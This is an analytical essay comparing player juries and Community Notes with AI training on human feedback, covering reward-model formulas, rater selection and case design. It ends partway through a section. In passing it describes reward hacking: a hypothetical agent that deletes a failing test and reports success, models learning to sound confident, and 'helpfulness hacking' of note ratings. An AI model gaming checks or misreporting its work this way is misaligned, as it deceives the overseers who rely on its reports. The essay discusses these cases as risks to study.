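# Player juries and community adjudication as precedents for crowdsourced AI feedback

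## Community juries and AI training on human feedback

A community jury is a group of ordinary users of an online platform whose combined judgments decide cases. A case may concern a player suspected of cheating, an editor who keeps starting arguments, or a widely shared post that may mislead people. Wikipedia has had an elected jury since 2004. Game companies followed in the early 2010s, when they had millions of players and far too few staff to read the complaints. In 2021, Twitter (now X) began letting users vote on corrections to posts.

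Companies that build AI systems now rely on the judgment of crowds too. Nobody has written a rule that separates good answers from poor ones on every subject, so developers show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the model on the choices. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its designers have to decide whose judgment counts, what the judges see, and what to do when they disagree. Platforms faced the same decisions for years, in public, with some users who had good reason to manipulate the system. How much of that experience applies to RLHF depends on how similar the two processes are.

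### How a community jury works

A case starts when a player reports a teammate for abuse after a match. One report proves little, since people also report teammates for playing badly, so a platform may wait for more. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) puts the threshold at hundreds of reports over dozens of matches for the Tribunal, the jury that Riot Games ran for its team game League of Legends.

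The platform then assembles a case file. Jurors did not see the event, so the file is all they have. Overwatch, Valve's jury for the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, gave jurors eight rounds of replay. According to Rock Paper Shotgun, the accused appeared only as "The Suspect", and Valve left out the other players' names and the chat.

Valve chose its jurors, called "investigators", based on figures such as wins and hours played, Engadget reported when the system launched. Riot let any player who had reached level 30 vote, according to Ten Ton Hammer's *League of Legends Reveals Tribunal Statistics to Punish or Pardon Reported Players* (2011).

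Jurors chose from a few fixed options. In the Tribunal, they could punish or pardon. Overwatch listed four charges, and for each one the investigator chose between "Insufficient Evidence" and "Evident beyond a reasonable doubt". That wording set a standard of proof, so an investigator who only suspected cheating had to choose "Insufficient Evidence".

A decision rule turns the votes into a verdict. The Tribunal used a majority. X's Community Notes uses bridging, which ranks notes by the approval they receive across groups that usually disagree, so a note with thousands of supporters on one side of politics can still fail.

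Companies have tended to keep some control over the sanctions that follow a verdict. A "punish" verdict in the early Tribunal meant a temporary ban, according to MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal*. In Overwatch, the investigators reached a collective verdict and Valve then decided whether to ban the player. Community Notes doesn't ban anyone, and a successful note appears under the post.

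The last stage, where one exists, is an appeal to somebody who can undo the result, usually company staff. On Wikipedia, a sanctioned editor can ask the arbitrators themselves to lift the sanction.

Users never run this whole sequence. *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014), an ethnographic study, describes the Tribunal as a hybrid system that combined players' norms with rules written by Riot. Riot also chose the evidence and the penalties. An AI developer has much the same role when it writes the instructions for the people who compare answers.

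### The main precedents

Four systems supply most of the evidence. They differ a good deal in size and in how they ended up.

By December 2011, seven months after the Tribunal launched, players had cast around 16 million votes and punished 1.4% of the game's population, Ten Ton Hammer reported. In April 2013, Blackburn and Kwak collected every available case from three of the game's regions, a total of 1.46 million. Despite this scale, Riot removed the Tribunal from the game in 2014, according to RiftFeed's *Remember Tribunal?* (2022).

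GGRecon's *What does Overwatch mean in CS2?* recounts that Valve disabled Overwatch, its community jury, around the time it announced Counter-Strike 2, and restored it for selected players in April 2024. In August 2026 it returned again for a small group. *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) reports that players' decisions no longer directly affect the suspect and instead serve as training data for VACNet, the neural network Valve uses to detect cheats. The system is now called the "VACNet Labeling System", according to PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026).

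Community Notes has spread furthest. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) lists versions at Meta, YouTube and TikTok. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee differs from the others because it has few members, who are elected and explain their decisions in writing.

| Precedent | Dates | Who judged | What they judged | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Legends Tribunal | 2011–2014 | Players at level 30 or above | Abuse and deliberate sabotage by players with many reports against them | Riot Games removed it |
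| Counter-Strike Overwatch | 2013 to about 2023; limited returns in 2024 and 2026 | Players whom Valve selected, at first on wins and hours played | Replays of possible cheating or sabotage | Verdicts now train Valve's cheat detector |
| Wikipedia arbitration | 2004 to the present | A small committee of elected volunteer editors | Disputes over editors' conduct that other procedures had failed to settle | Still in operation |
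| Community Notes | 2021 to the present | Users who sign up as contributors | Whether a note adds helpful context to a post | Runs on X; other large platforms have introduced or tested versions |

### How training on human feedback works

In AI training, the equivalent of a complaint is a prompt. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a common blood-pressure drug. The language model writes two answers, which differ because it picks words partly at random. Answer A includes a warning that the combination can strain the kidneys and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. Answer B is that there is no problem. A rater, a person who judges AI outputs, reads both and picks A. That choice is a label, a judgment used as a training example.

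A developer may collect many thousands of such labels, but even that number covers only a sliver of what users will ask. The next step is therefore to train a reward model, a second model that learns from the labels to score answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces one number, r. Developers usually fit it with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

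The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which turns a gap in score into a probability. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is also used to rank players from game results. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If r(A) is 2.0 and r(B) is 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the chance is about 82%.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices raters made. The usual penalty for each label is −ln(P), where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B. The push on the score gap is 1 − P, which is 0.18 for A and 0.82 for B, so the less probable choice moves the gap more than four times as far.

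Unlike a jury's majority rule, the formula takes the size of the split into account. If 70 of 100 raters pick A over B, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85; if 90 pick A, it is 2.20. A majority rule would treat the two cases as identical. But a developer may well buy only one judgment per pair, which can't show whether people are divided or unanimous. The reward model can then reflect the division only if raters made opposite choices on similar pairs.

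The other property is that only the gap between scores matters. Adding five points to both answers' scores doesn't change the predicted preference between them. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, and nothing in them corresponds to the line between guilty and not guilty. A comparison of two terrible answers can still produce a confident label.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, so that the algorithm maximises

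r(answer) − β × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the current model writes this answer, π₀ is the same probability for the model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times more likely loses 0.23 points. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the same preference formula to the language model's own probabilities.

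### The two processes side by side

| Stage | Community jury | AI training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What opens a case | A complaint from a user, or a post that someone thinks misleading | A prompt that the developer selects |
| What the judge sees | A file on something that has already happened | A prompt and two or more answers |
| Who judges | Users of the platform, mostly unpaid | Mostly paid workers, sometimes users or another AI model |
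| The usual question | Did this person break a rule? | Which answer is better? |
| How judgments combine | A vote count or formula for each case | One reward model, which the developer fits to all cases together |
| What follows | A ban, a pardon or a visible note | A change in the model's behaviour for all its users |
| How to correct a mistake | Appeal | New labels and more training |

The right-hand column describes basic RLHF, which leading laboratories now combine with other methods. In its June 2026 system card for the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says its crowd workers do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also says that post-training, the stage after the model has learned from a large body of general data, aims at the values in a document called Claude's constitution. For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says the training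 data may include data from users' feedback and bug reports.

Google's account is similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data in post-training and, among the safety measures, "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". A critic here is normally a model that grades another model's answers. The card gives no proportions, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the grading people still do. Google (2026) still named human-preference data in its July summary of what Gemini learns from, so people do some of it.

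Gemini 3 Pro's training also included problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Programs can often check proofs and code without a jury. The jury precedents are relevant to the rest of training, where people's opinions are the only way to judge an answer.

### Where the comparison is weak

A jury's verdict settles one case, so if the Tribunal wrongly punished a player, the harm fell mainly on that player, who could at least complain. A rater's label has a wider effect because the reward model combines it with all the others and applies the result to millions of prompts that no rater saw. Random errors partly cancel out when labels are combined, which is an advantage over a jury, but errors that most raters share do not, and they leave no single decision for anyone to appeal.

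Training on human labels may also fail to carry over to the situations where the developer needs it. In a research post that MarketNews reprinted, Anthropic examined why some of its models had misbehaved while working as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. At the time of Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training was RLHF on ordinary chats without tools. Anthropic now thinks the misbehaviour came largely from the earlier general training, and that the later training did too little to discourage it. A jury on abusive chat would not be expected to deter players from using a cheat program to see through walls, but AI developers have to rely on that kind of transfer because they cannot collect labels for every situation.

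Game juries and AI raters also often answer different kinds of questions. Whether a player used software to aim has a true answer, even if jurors cannot always find it, but there may be no true answer to which of two poems is better. Treating the minority as careless might therefore be reasonable in a cheating case, but it would be a mistake when raters split on the poems. Juries also differ from one another. Blackburn and Kwak call Overwatch's decision "somewhat black-and-white" and the Tribunal's much vaguer, since a player who keeps dying may be sabotaging the team or may just be bad at the game. Lessons from Overwatch should therefore transfer best to labeling whether an answer breaks a stated rule, which is close to the safety work that Anthropic gives its crowd workers. For matters of tone or taste, Community Notes is probably the closer precedent, since its raters judge helpfulness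 and its designers expected them to disagree.

The most serious difference is that training adjusts the model to win the jury's approval. Players also adapt to a jury, for example by learning which insults get them reported, but they do so slowly and with limited interest. A training run produces huge numbers of answers and reinforces whatever scores well. Suppose that raters, all else equal, pick the more confident of two answers 55% of the time. That bias would change a jury's decision in a few close cases, but in the formula it becomes a bonus of about 0.2 points for sounding confident. Because the bonus is available on every answer, training will push the model to sound confident wherever it can.

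Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, expect this problem if developers train language models to write notes that the community will rate highly. They call it "helpfulness hacking", where notes become persuasive and seemingly neutral without being accurate. Their proposed reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note and then compute its bridging score. This is a broader target than the preferences of a small group of hired labellers, but a model could still learn to exploit it. They also worry that a model that only maximised the score would write bland notes that offend nobody. Community Notes developed its scoring around notes by human volunteers, who were not optimising against it on anything like this scale, so its record with those notes is weaker evidence of how well it would work on notes from a model trained to score highly.

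## Choosing who may judge

Before collecting any labels, an AI developer has to decide whose preferences the reward model should learn. Platforms have chosen jurors by experience, by their record of good judging, by election, and by drawing panels from a pool.

### Experience thresholds

Riot had the simplest rule. When the Tribunal opened, only League of Legends players at level 30, the maximum, could judge. Surrender at 20's *The Tribunal Prerelease* (2011) carried the invitation to "all level 30 summoners" (players). Jurors also needed a clean record, which PC Gamer described as never having been banned and Destructoid, more narrowly, as never having been banned for leaving games.

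Kou and Nardi, who did their fieldwork between October 2011 and December 2013, give the entry level as 20. The level was 30 in May 2011, and Ten Ton Hammer still reported 30 that December, but an earlier paper by Kou and Nardi, from February 2013, already gives 20. Riot probably lowered the level between December 2011 and February 2013.

A level threshold means that throwaway accounts take a long time to qualify and that jurors know the game well enough to tell sabotage from a bad match. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) describes the jurors as players who had spent enough time on the game to count as "experts". But time spent playing is weak evidence of maturity. Destructoid's writer had met plenty of level-30 "kids" and doubted that the rule would keep them out. The rule also excluded newcomers, who may have been less used to abuse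 than the veterans judging it.

Valve used more measures to choose jurors for Overwatch and published no cut-offs. Rock Paper Shotgun lists account age, skill group and a low number of reports among these measures. Requiring few reports keeps likely cheats from judging other cheats. It also excludes honest players who attract false reports, and these players have the most to lose from a careless jury.

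### A record of good judging

Community Notes has few entry requirements. Under the rules that Twitter published in 2022, when the programme was called Birdwatch, a contributor needed a verified phone number, six months on the platform and no recent rule violations. Meta's *Community Notes* sets similar conditions and a minimum age of 18. A representative of X told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the company admits applicants every week in a "fair and randomized process". That makes it harder for a group to join all at once, but contributors are still drawn only from people who chose to apply.

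New contributors then face a stricter test. They can rate notes but can't write them until their Rating Impact score, which starts at zero, reaches five. The score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status. Writers whose notes repeatedly end up as "Not Helpful" can temporarily lose the right to write. According to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, the company first applied the rating requirement to newcomers, then extended it to everyone because it had raised the average quality of notes so much. The company was judging its own rule, but the mechanism is plausible because bad writers have to do some useful rating before they can do any damage.

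The rule favours people who can predict what the community will decide. A specialist who is often right when the crowd is wrong will advance slowly. AI developers risk overlooking such people when they hire raters for their agreement with the company's own staff.

### Elections and panels

Editors of the English Wikipedia elect their arbitrators in a yearly secret ballot. Candidates need at least 500 edits to articles and voters need 150, which excludes occasional editors. An election can show whether other editors trust a candidate, which an edit count cannot, and arbitrators need that trust because they settle cases by discussion. The committee has about fifteen members, all willing to campaign and then spend their free time on other editors' disputes. A candidate who has made enemies by enforcing an unpopular rule may lose because of it. A committee this small could not give an AI developer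 a million labels, but it might write the instructions for raters.

Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, began sending disputes between buyers and sellers to panels of users in 2012. Volunteers with established accounts joined a pool that included both buyers and sellers, and early panels had 31 members. Drawing from a pool stops the parties from picking their judges, but it doesn't balance the panel. If 70% of the pool were buyers, a random panel of 31 would have a buyer majority about 99 times in 100. A quota would balance buyers and sellers, but whoever set it would have to decide in advance which divisions between people matter.

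On Taobao, the division between buyers and sellers mattered a little. *Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang, 2024) found that jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. The bias shrank by nearly 95% as jurors went from no experience to the median amount, and in simulations it changed at most 2% of outcomes. This is reassuring for disputes that evidence can largely settle, but less so for questions of taste or politics, where experience may give people no reason to converge.

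### Who turns up

Most people who are allowed to judge don't. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) count 1,408,000 people who had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. About 605,000 are active in a month, and about 40,000 of those write notes. X has several hundred million users, so well under 1% take part. Kou and Nardi interviewed 37 League of Legends players, 11 of whom had judged cases. That share is surely too high for players in general, because 15 of the 37 had answered a thread on Riot's own forum.

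A small share of participants gives most of the ratings. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that about 20% of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the top 1% of raters gave 23.1% of ratings and the top 10% gave 61.5%. Note writing is also concentrated, with 1% of authors having written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues.

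Opening the programme to more people hasn't changed this. Nudo and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one person does everything. The coefficient rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and has stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 since.

Nudo and colleagues also found that the busiest raters were more politically polarised than the rest and more inclined to return to notes about the same authors. When the researchers reran X's published scoring code without some of these users, a substantially different set of notes appeared, and whether a note appeared often depended on a few dozen people. However, the political analysis covers only the tenth of ratings where the researchers could infer the post author's party. Some of the change in the results would also come from deleting that many ratings, whoever had given them.

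*Two Fault Lines* points out that decisions that depend on occasional raters are noisier because the algorithm has little information about each rater. These raters also may not stay. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 46% of the authors who contributed in the first half of 2023 were still active a year later, and 29% were still active in the first half of 2025.

Capping each juror's work is an easy but partial remedy. The Tribunal allowed three cases a day at launch, according to PC Gamer, and 20 in Kou and Nardi's account. Kou still judged over 1,200 cases for the research. One enthusiast made little difference to any verdict, because each case had 100 to 150 jurors. When a developer buys only one judgment per comparison, no other raters dilute an enthusiast's influence, so a rater who supplies a tenth of the labels provides that share of the reward model's evidence.

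Volunteers also choose what to work on. X lets ordinary users request a note on a post. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,689,152 people had done so in the feature's first ten months, more than have ever rated or written a note. Among 98,685 English-language posts with five or more requests, contributors were less likely to write notes on political posts and more likely to write them on posts about entertainment or finance. Political posts may be harder to refute with a source, but whatever the reason, the people writing notes had different priorities from the people requesting them.

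*Beyond Community Notes* (2025), a framework for designing such systems, raises the possibility of making every user a contributor by default. That would remove the barrier to entry, but the people who enjoy judging would presumably still do most of the judging. AI developers have an advantage because they can pay raters and assign the comparisons. They can also record who gave each label, so they can adjust the mix of raters afterwards.

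### Jury Learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets a developer choose whose opinions should decide, then predicts what those people would think. A standard classifier for abusive comments learns from majority or average labels, and its output doesn't show who would disagree.

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator (a person who labelled the training data) would rate a new comment. It combines a language model, which represents the text, with the kind of recommender system that predicts a viewer's opinion of a film. The inputs include the annotator's identity and group memberships as well as the comment.
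2. The developer fills a jury's seats by description, for example six women and six men, with a set number from each racial group. The composition can depend on the subject, so that a comment about women's issues goes to a jury with more women.
3. The system draws real annotators at random to fit the description, predicts each one's rating and takes the mean. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the paper's evaluation.
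4. The verdict is the median of the 100 means. If three draws gave 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3 on a scale where 1 or more counts as toxic, the median would be 1.1 and the comment would be toxic. A few odd juries, or a few badly predicted jurors, hardly move it.

The training data held 107,620 social media comments, each rated on a scale from 0 to 4 by five of the 17,280 annotators. When the researchers reduced the scale to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time, so the choice of jury could affect many verdicts.

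On unseen comments, Jury Learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, against 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black annotators, its error was 0.65, against 1.12 for the classifier. The researchers also used 550 comments with ten real ratings each, treating each set of ten as a small jury. Jury Learning's error on the mean rating was 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier.

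Another test by Gordon and colleagues weakens the case for filling juries by demographic quota. When they removed the annotators' identities and left only their groups, the error rose to 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement over the standard classifier, and most of the improvement came from knowing the individual. Two women of the same age and politics can disagree about an insult, and either could fill a seat reserved for a woman.

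The researchers asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries with the system, and could analyse 16 of the results. The original pool was in effect a jury that was 74% White, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors. On average, the moderators' juries changed 13.6% of decisions between toxic and non-toxic. Annotators had already disagreed more often on the comments that changed (46.4% of the time) than on the rest (37.2%).

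The composition of the juries may not account for all of that 13.6%. The moderators' juries were compared with a standard classifier, so the method changed along with the membership, and some decisions may have changed because Jury Learning predicts better. Running the original mix of annotators through the same system would have separated the two effects.

A model predicts how each of these jurors would judge the comment, without any of them reading it. When a group has few annotators, the model has little data to learn from. The interface does not fill seats from a group that is too small, so the researchers had to drop about 4% of the seats the moderators requested. A developer who might want a group's opinion later has to recruit enough annotators from that group at the start.

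### Who has rated AI answers

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the work of about 40 contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI selected them partly for how well their labels agreed with the researchers' own. In a small voluntary survey of the contractors, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, ahead of American. The selection probably made the labels more consistent, but the paper does not claim that the contractors represented the model's future users.

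Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought feedback from a wider pool of people in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries and recorded 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The dataset links each participant's ratings to a survey of their background and values, so researchers can check whether a model that one group prefers does poorly with another. Participants came through an online research platform and the conversations were mainly in English, so the dataset does not include a representative sample of each country.

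Later projects went further on language and sampling. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released nearly 200,000 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Recruiting a broader pool of raters achieves little if every answer on offer reflects the same outlook, because raters cannot express a preference that none of the answers satisfies. OpenAI's CoVal dataset, released in January 2026, partly avoids this problem by including the criteria that about 1,000 people in 19 countries thought an answer should meet.

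These datasets are still small compared with the private data that companies train on. Developers rarely publish who supplied their private data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has corrected an unbalanced pool of contributors.

### Reweighting an unbalanced pool

Suppose that 1,000 people compare a brief answer with a detailed one. Of these, 800 are under 40 and 200 are older. The brief answer appeals to 60% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones. Counting everyone equally, its share is

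0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54

and the brief answer wins. If the developer wants the two age groups to count equally, the share becomes

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45

and it loses. In the reward model's terms, the best-fitting gap moves from +0.16 in favour of the brief answer to −0.20.

No rater changed their mind, so the result depends on the target the developer chose. The detailed answer wins once older people carry more than a third of the weight. If 30% of the product's users are over 40, weights that match the users keep the brief answer ahead, at 51%. The developer has to defend the target on other grounds, such as who uses the model or whom a bad answer would hurt.

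Reweighting also costs precision. To bring 200 people up to half the total, each older rater needs a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each younger one gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted raters who would provide about the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

The developer has paid for 1,000 judgments but gets the precision of 640. The 95% margin of error on the 45% is about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for a pool recruited half from each group. The detailed answer still clearly wins, but with 100 raters in the same proportions, the margin would be about 11 points and the result would be uncertain. The loss grows quickly as the smaller group shrinks. If only 5% of the 1,000 raters were older, the same correction would leave the precision of 190 judgments.

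Each older rater's ratings, including careless ones, now count four times as much as a younger rater's. The weighting also doesn't make these 200 people typical of their age group, since they are still the ones who signed up. A developer who decides on the mix of raters before hiring can recruit to match it and avoid the loss of precision that weighting causes.

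## Preparing the cases and wording the question

A platform has to decide what its jurors will read and what to ask them about it. The League of Legends Tribunal shows the effects of both choices unusually well, because researchers and players copied its case files in bulk and tried to work out what had influenced the jurors' decisions.

### From report to verdict

A League of Legends match sets two teams of five against each other for 20 to 50 minutes. Afterwards, each player could report any of the other nine by picking one of ten categories, and could also add a short comment. Seven categories counted towards a Tribunal case: offensive language, verbal abuse, negative attitude, spamming, an inappropriate name, assisting the enemy team and "intentional feeding", which means dying on purpose to make the opponents stronger. Riot left out the other three, which were unskilled play, refusing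 to communicate and leaving the match. Blackburn and Kwak point out that players knew Riot didn't punish unskilled play, so a player angry at a weak teammate might report them for feeding instead.

When a player had collected enough reports, Riot randomly selected up to five of the reported matches and combined them into one case. The cases the researchers collected in April 2013 averaged about four matches. For each match, jurors could see the full chat log, the final scores, its length, and each report's category and comments. Riot removed the players' names, and jurors couldn't see who was friends with whom.

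Jurors voted to punish or pardon, or skipped the case if they felt unsure. At launch, they had to keep the file open for at least a minute before voting, according to PC Gamer's *Using League of Legends new peer review system to judge griefers*. The daily limit on cases also discouraged careless voting. The Tribunal had no place for jurors to discuss a case. Each case received an estimated 100 to 150 votes, according to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, but Riot didn't disclose the number. At a minute per vote, jurors would have spent around two hours in total on each case.

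If the majority voted to punish, Riot emailed the player a link to a "reform card", a copy of the case file that anyone with the link could open. Riot's support staff at first checked every verdict before approving it, but by February 2013 they were concentrating on the close votes.

### What jurors could see

Blackburn and Kwak tested which parts of the file predicted the verdict. The scores, the reports and the chat each predicted it about equally well, and all three together predicted it better than any one alone. The most informative item was the tone of the accused player's own messages. They measured tone with a list of about 1,000 words that people had rated as pleasant or unpleasant, and it helped to predict the verdict even when the complaint was about something other than language. The second most informative item was the number of teammates who had reported the player for verbal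 abuse.

That second result has two possible explanations. Behaviour that several teammates reported was probably worse. But jurors could also see that several people had complained, and some may have voted on that alone. To separate the two, Riot would have had to hide the reports from some of the jurors on each case.

Jurors knew how a match had ended but couldn't watch it, whereas Overwatch investigators had a replay. In feeding cases, jurors had to infer from a scoreboard whether a player had died on purpose. One of PC Gamer's first cases concerned a player who had died 15 times in 16 minutes, which could also happen to a very weak beginner. But the player had also bought three pairs of boots whose bonuses don't combine and had told the team in chat about getting high, which made the case much stronger.

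The file also left out the chat in the lobbies where players gather before and after a match. One player told Kou and Nardi about being toxic only there, "because I knew no one could see it". Riot had these messages, though, and an employee who saw them upheld the player's ban. *Reality of the Tribunal and Refocusing on Positive Player Behavior* (Moobeat, 2013) reproduces a post in which Jeffrey Lin, Riot's lead designer of social systems, gave adding lobby chat a lower priority than a new project to restrict abusive players' chat.

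People who rate an AI agent have the same blind spot if they see only its final message. For example, an agent that can't fix a program might delete the test that the program fails and report success. A rater who sees only that report will prefer it to an honest admission of failure, and training will then reinforce the false report.

### A deliberately vague standard

Riot gave jurors little guidance on what deserved punishment. Its official rules, the Summoner's Code, included "Support Your Team" and "Show Humility in Victory, and Grace in Defeat". One of the 37 players Kou and Nardi interviewed complained that, under this wording, players could report anyone for not enjoying a victory.

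Riot was deliberately vague about what counted as inappropriate behavior. In *Is inappropriate player behavior purposefully vague*, a forum thread that obsesse (2016) started, a moderator quotes the Tribunal's FAQ, in which Riot argued that its own rules "could unnecessarily influence the community". The moderator adds that people would use a precise list to misbehave without technically breaking the rules. A Tribunal designer told Kou and Nardi that Riot also used the system to learn what players considered appropriate.

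Players responded by writing the missing rules themselves. One forum guide at first defined offensive language as anything that makes others uncomfortable. A commenter wanted the definition to take context and intent into account. The guide's editor replied that some words are offensive in any context and that tolerating them would spread them, and the final version adopted the editor's view. Riot placed the guide at the top of its forum. A few people in a forum thread had settled a point that Riot had left to the whole community, although jurors who never read the forum could still decide it differently.

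Others tried to infer the standard from the verdicts. One player downloaded a large number of games and counted words. Jurors had punished 62% of the accused who never wrote "noob", about 75% of those who wrote it up to eight times and about 85% of those who wrote it more often. They had punished 87% of those who used one particular racial slur a single time. These figures don't show that a word caused the verdict, because someone who types "noob" nine times in a match has probably also typed worse insults. But they gave players a better idea than the Summoner's Code did of what jurors would punish, including players who wanted to go as far as they could without being punished.

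Jurors' standards also varied by region. In *Exploring Cyberbullying*, 17.1% of reports of abusive language in Korea ended in a pardon, compared with 14.3% in North America and 9.7% in Western Europe. Korean jurors were the most united on sabotage, with an "overwhelming majority" for punishment in 48% of cases, about twice the share elsewhere. The researchers attribute the Korean leniency on abuse to a gaming custom of picking on the weakest player, though the offences may also have differed between regions. This variation is useful to a company that wants to learn local norms, but it is a fault in the question if the company wants one standard for everybody. An AI developer has to choose between these aims before writing instructions, since "pick the answer you prefer" suits learning local norms and a detailed rule suits setting a single standard.

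### Why jurors punished almost everyone

In the Tribunal's first year, 51% of cases ended in a guilty verdict, according to Riot figures that MOBAFire (2012) published. In the cases that researchers collected in April 2013, the guilty rate was 80.9% in North America, 86.0% in Western Europe and 85.0% in Korea. Riot took the Tribunal down in early 2014, and the player PersianMG wrote a script to gather its most recent 100,000 North American cases. In those cases, 92.7% of players were punished (PCGamesN, *League of Legends tribunal study reveals 92.7% of summoners are punished*). The most common punishment was a first-time warning, and 1.11% of players received a permanent ban.

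In the 2013 post, Lin attributed the high rate to strict entry criteria, since only about 0.7% of North American accounts had enough reports to qualify for a case. Kotaku (2015) reports that Lin later thought jurors had become biased towards negative votes because they saw only examples of bad behaviour.

The punishment rate can't show which explanation is right. It depends on three quantities:

punishment rate = g × h + (1 − g) × f

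Here g is the share of accused players who deserve punishment, h is the share of those players whom jurors punish, and f is the share of the other accused players whom jurors punish. Suppose the filter is excellent and the jury is careful, with g at 94%, h at 98% and f at 10%. The punishment rate is then 0.94 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.10, or 92.7%. Now suppose only 80% deserve punishment and jurors punish 71.5% of the rest. The rate is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.715, which is also 92.7%. In 100,000 cases, the first jury wrongly punishes 600 players and the second 14,300.

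The rise in the punishment rate over time doesn't help much either, because Riot kept changing the system. In October 2012 it announced that it had made the Tribunal's algorithms "less lenient" because innocent players were very rarely banned while toxic ones more often escaped (Surrender at 20, 2012). League of Balkan's *New Updates to the Tribunal* (2013) reproduces a later notice in which Riot said it would stop picking matches for the case files purely at random and look for the ones that had sent the player to the Tribunal, with at least two per case. Jurors would then read more of a player's worst matches and fewer of the merely irritating ones. Both changes could have raised the punishment rate without any juror becoming harsher.

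Riot Games' *Will Tribunal Return?* (2018) also blames the small reward that jurors earned for each "successful" penalty, and says the Tribunal was "sometimes wildly inaccurate", especially while that reward was in place. But Moobeat's *New Tribunal Features* (2012) reports that Riot announced the end of the reward in September 2012. The punishment rate was higher afterwards, so the reward is a poor explanation for the 92.7%.

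The best evidence for a good filter comes from Riot's staff. Lin wrote that the company had assigned up to six support workers to many cases, and that they were much stricter than the jurors. Staff checked every case from four weeks of one international Tribunal and overturned two decisions. These results count against the idea that the jury was unusually harsh, but not against Lin's later theory that constant exposure to abuse biases jurors. Staff read the same one-sided queue for a living, so any such bias could be even stronger in them.

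Such exposure may not make people harsher, though. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a series of faces and gradually made the threatening ones rarer. People began to see neutral faces as threatening. If the effect also works in reverse, jurors who read vile abuse every day might let a mild insult pass. But a juror who knows that nine in ten files end in punishment has a reason to expect guilt, and may see it in an ambiguous file.

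The filter probably explains most of the 92.7%, because few players could attract hundreds of reports without doing something to deserve them. We can learn almost nothing from that figure about how jurors treated the few who had done nothing wrong. Riot could have measured this by adding files on innocent players. Fifty would have been plenty to distinguish a jury that wrongly punishes 10% of them from one that punishes 70%. The added files would have to include players who had attracted false reports, since even a biased jury might pardon someone whose chat log was obviously harmless.

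Besides bias, Lin gave two other reasons for closing the Tribunal. It was slow because of how Riot prepared the cases, since a player had to receive a great many reports and the case then needed a hundred or more votes. Lin also said that the system was available only in English, which is hard to reconcile with the 220,000 cases from Korea, where most of the chat was in Korean. Lin was still promising a new version in 2015. Three years later Riot said that the Tribunal wasn't coming back any time soon, and that its automated systems could issue a penalty in less than 15 minutes. It admitted that it had not yet replaced the Tribunal's role in dealing with trolling and intentional feeding, offences where a judge has to work out what the player meant to do.

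### One verdict or several questions

A single "punish" vote in the Tribunal could cover five matches and several alleged offences, and it didn't record which of them had persuaded the juror. Overwatch avoided part of this problem by asking about each of its four charges separately.

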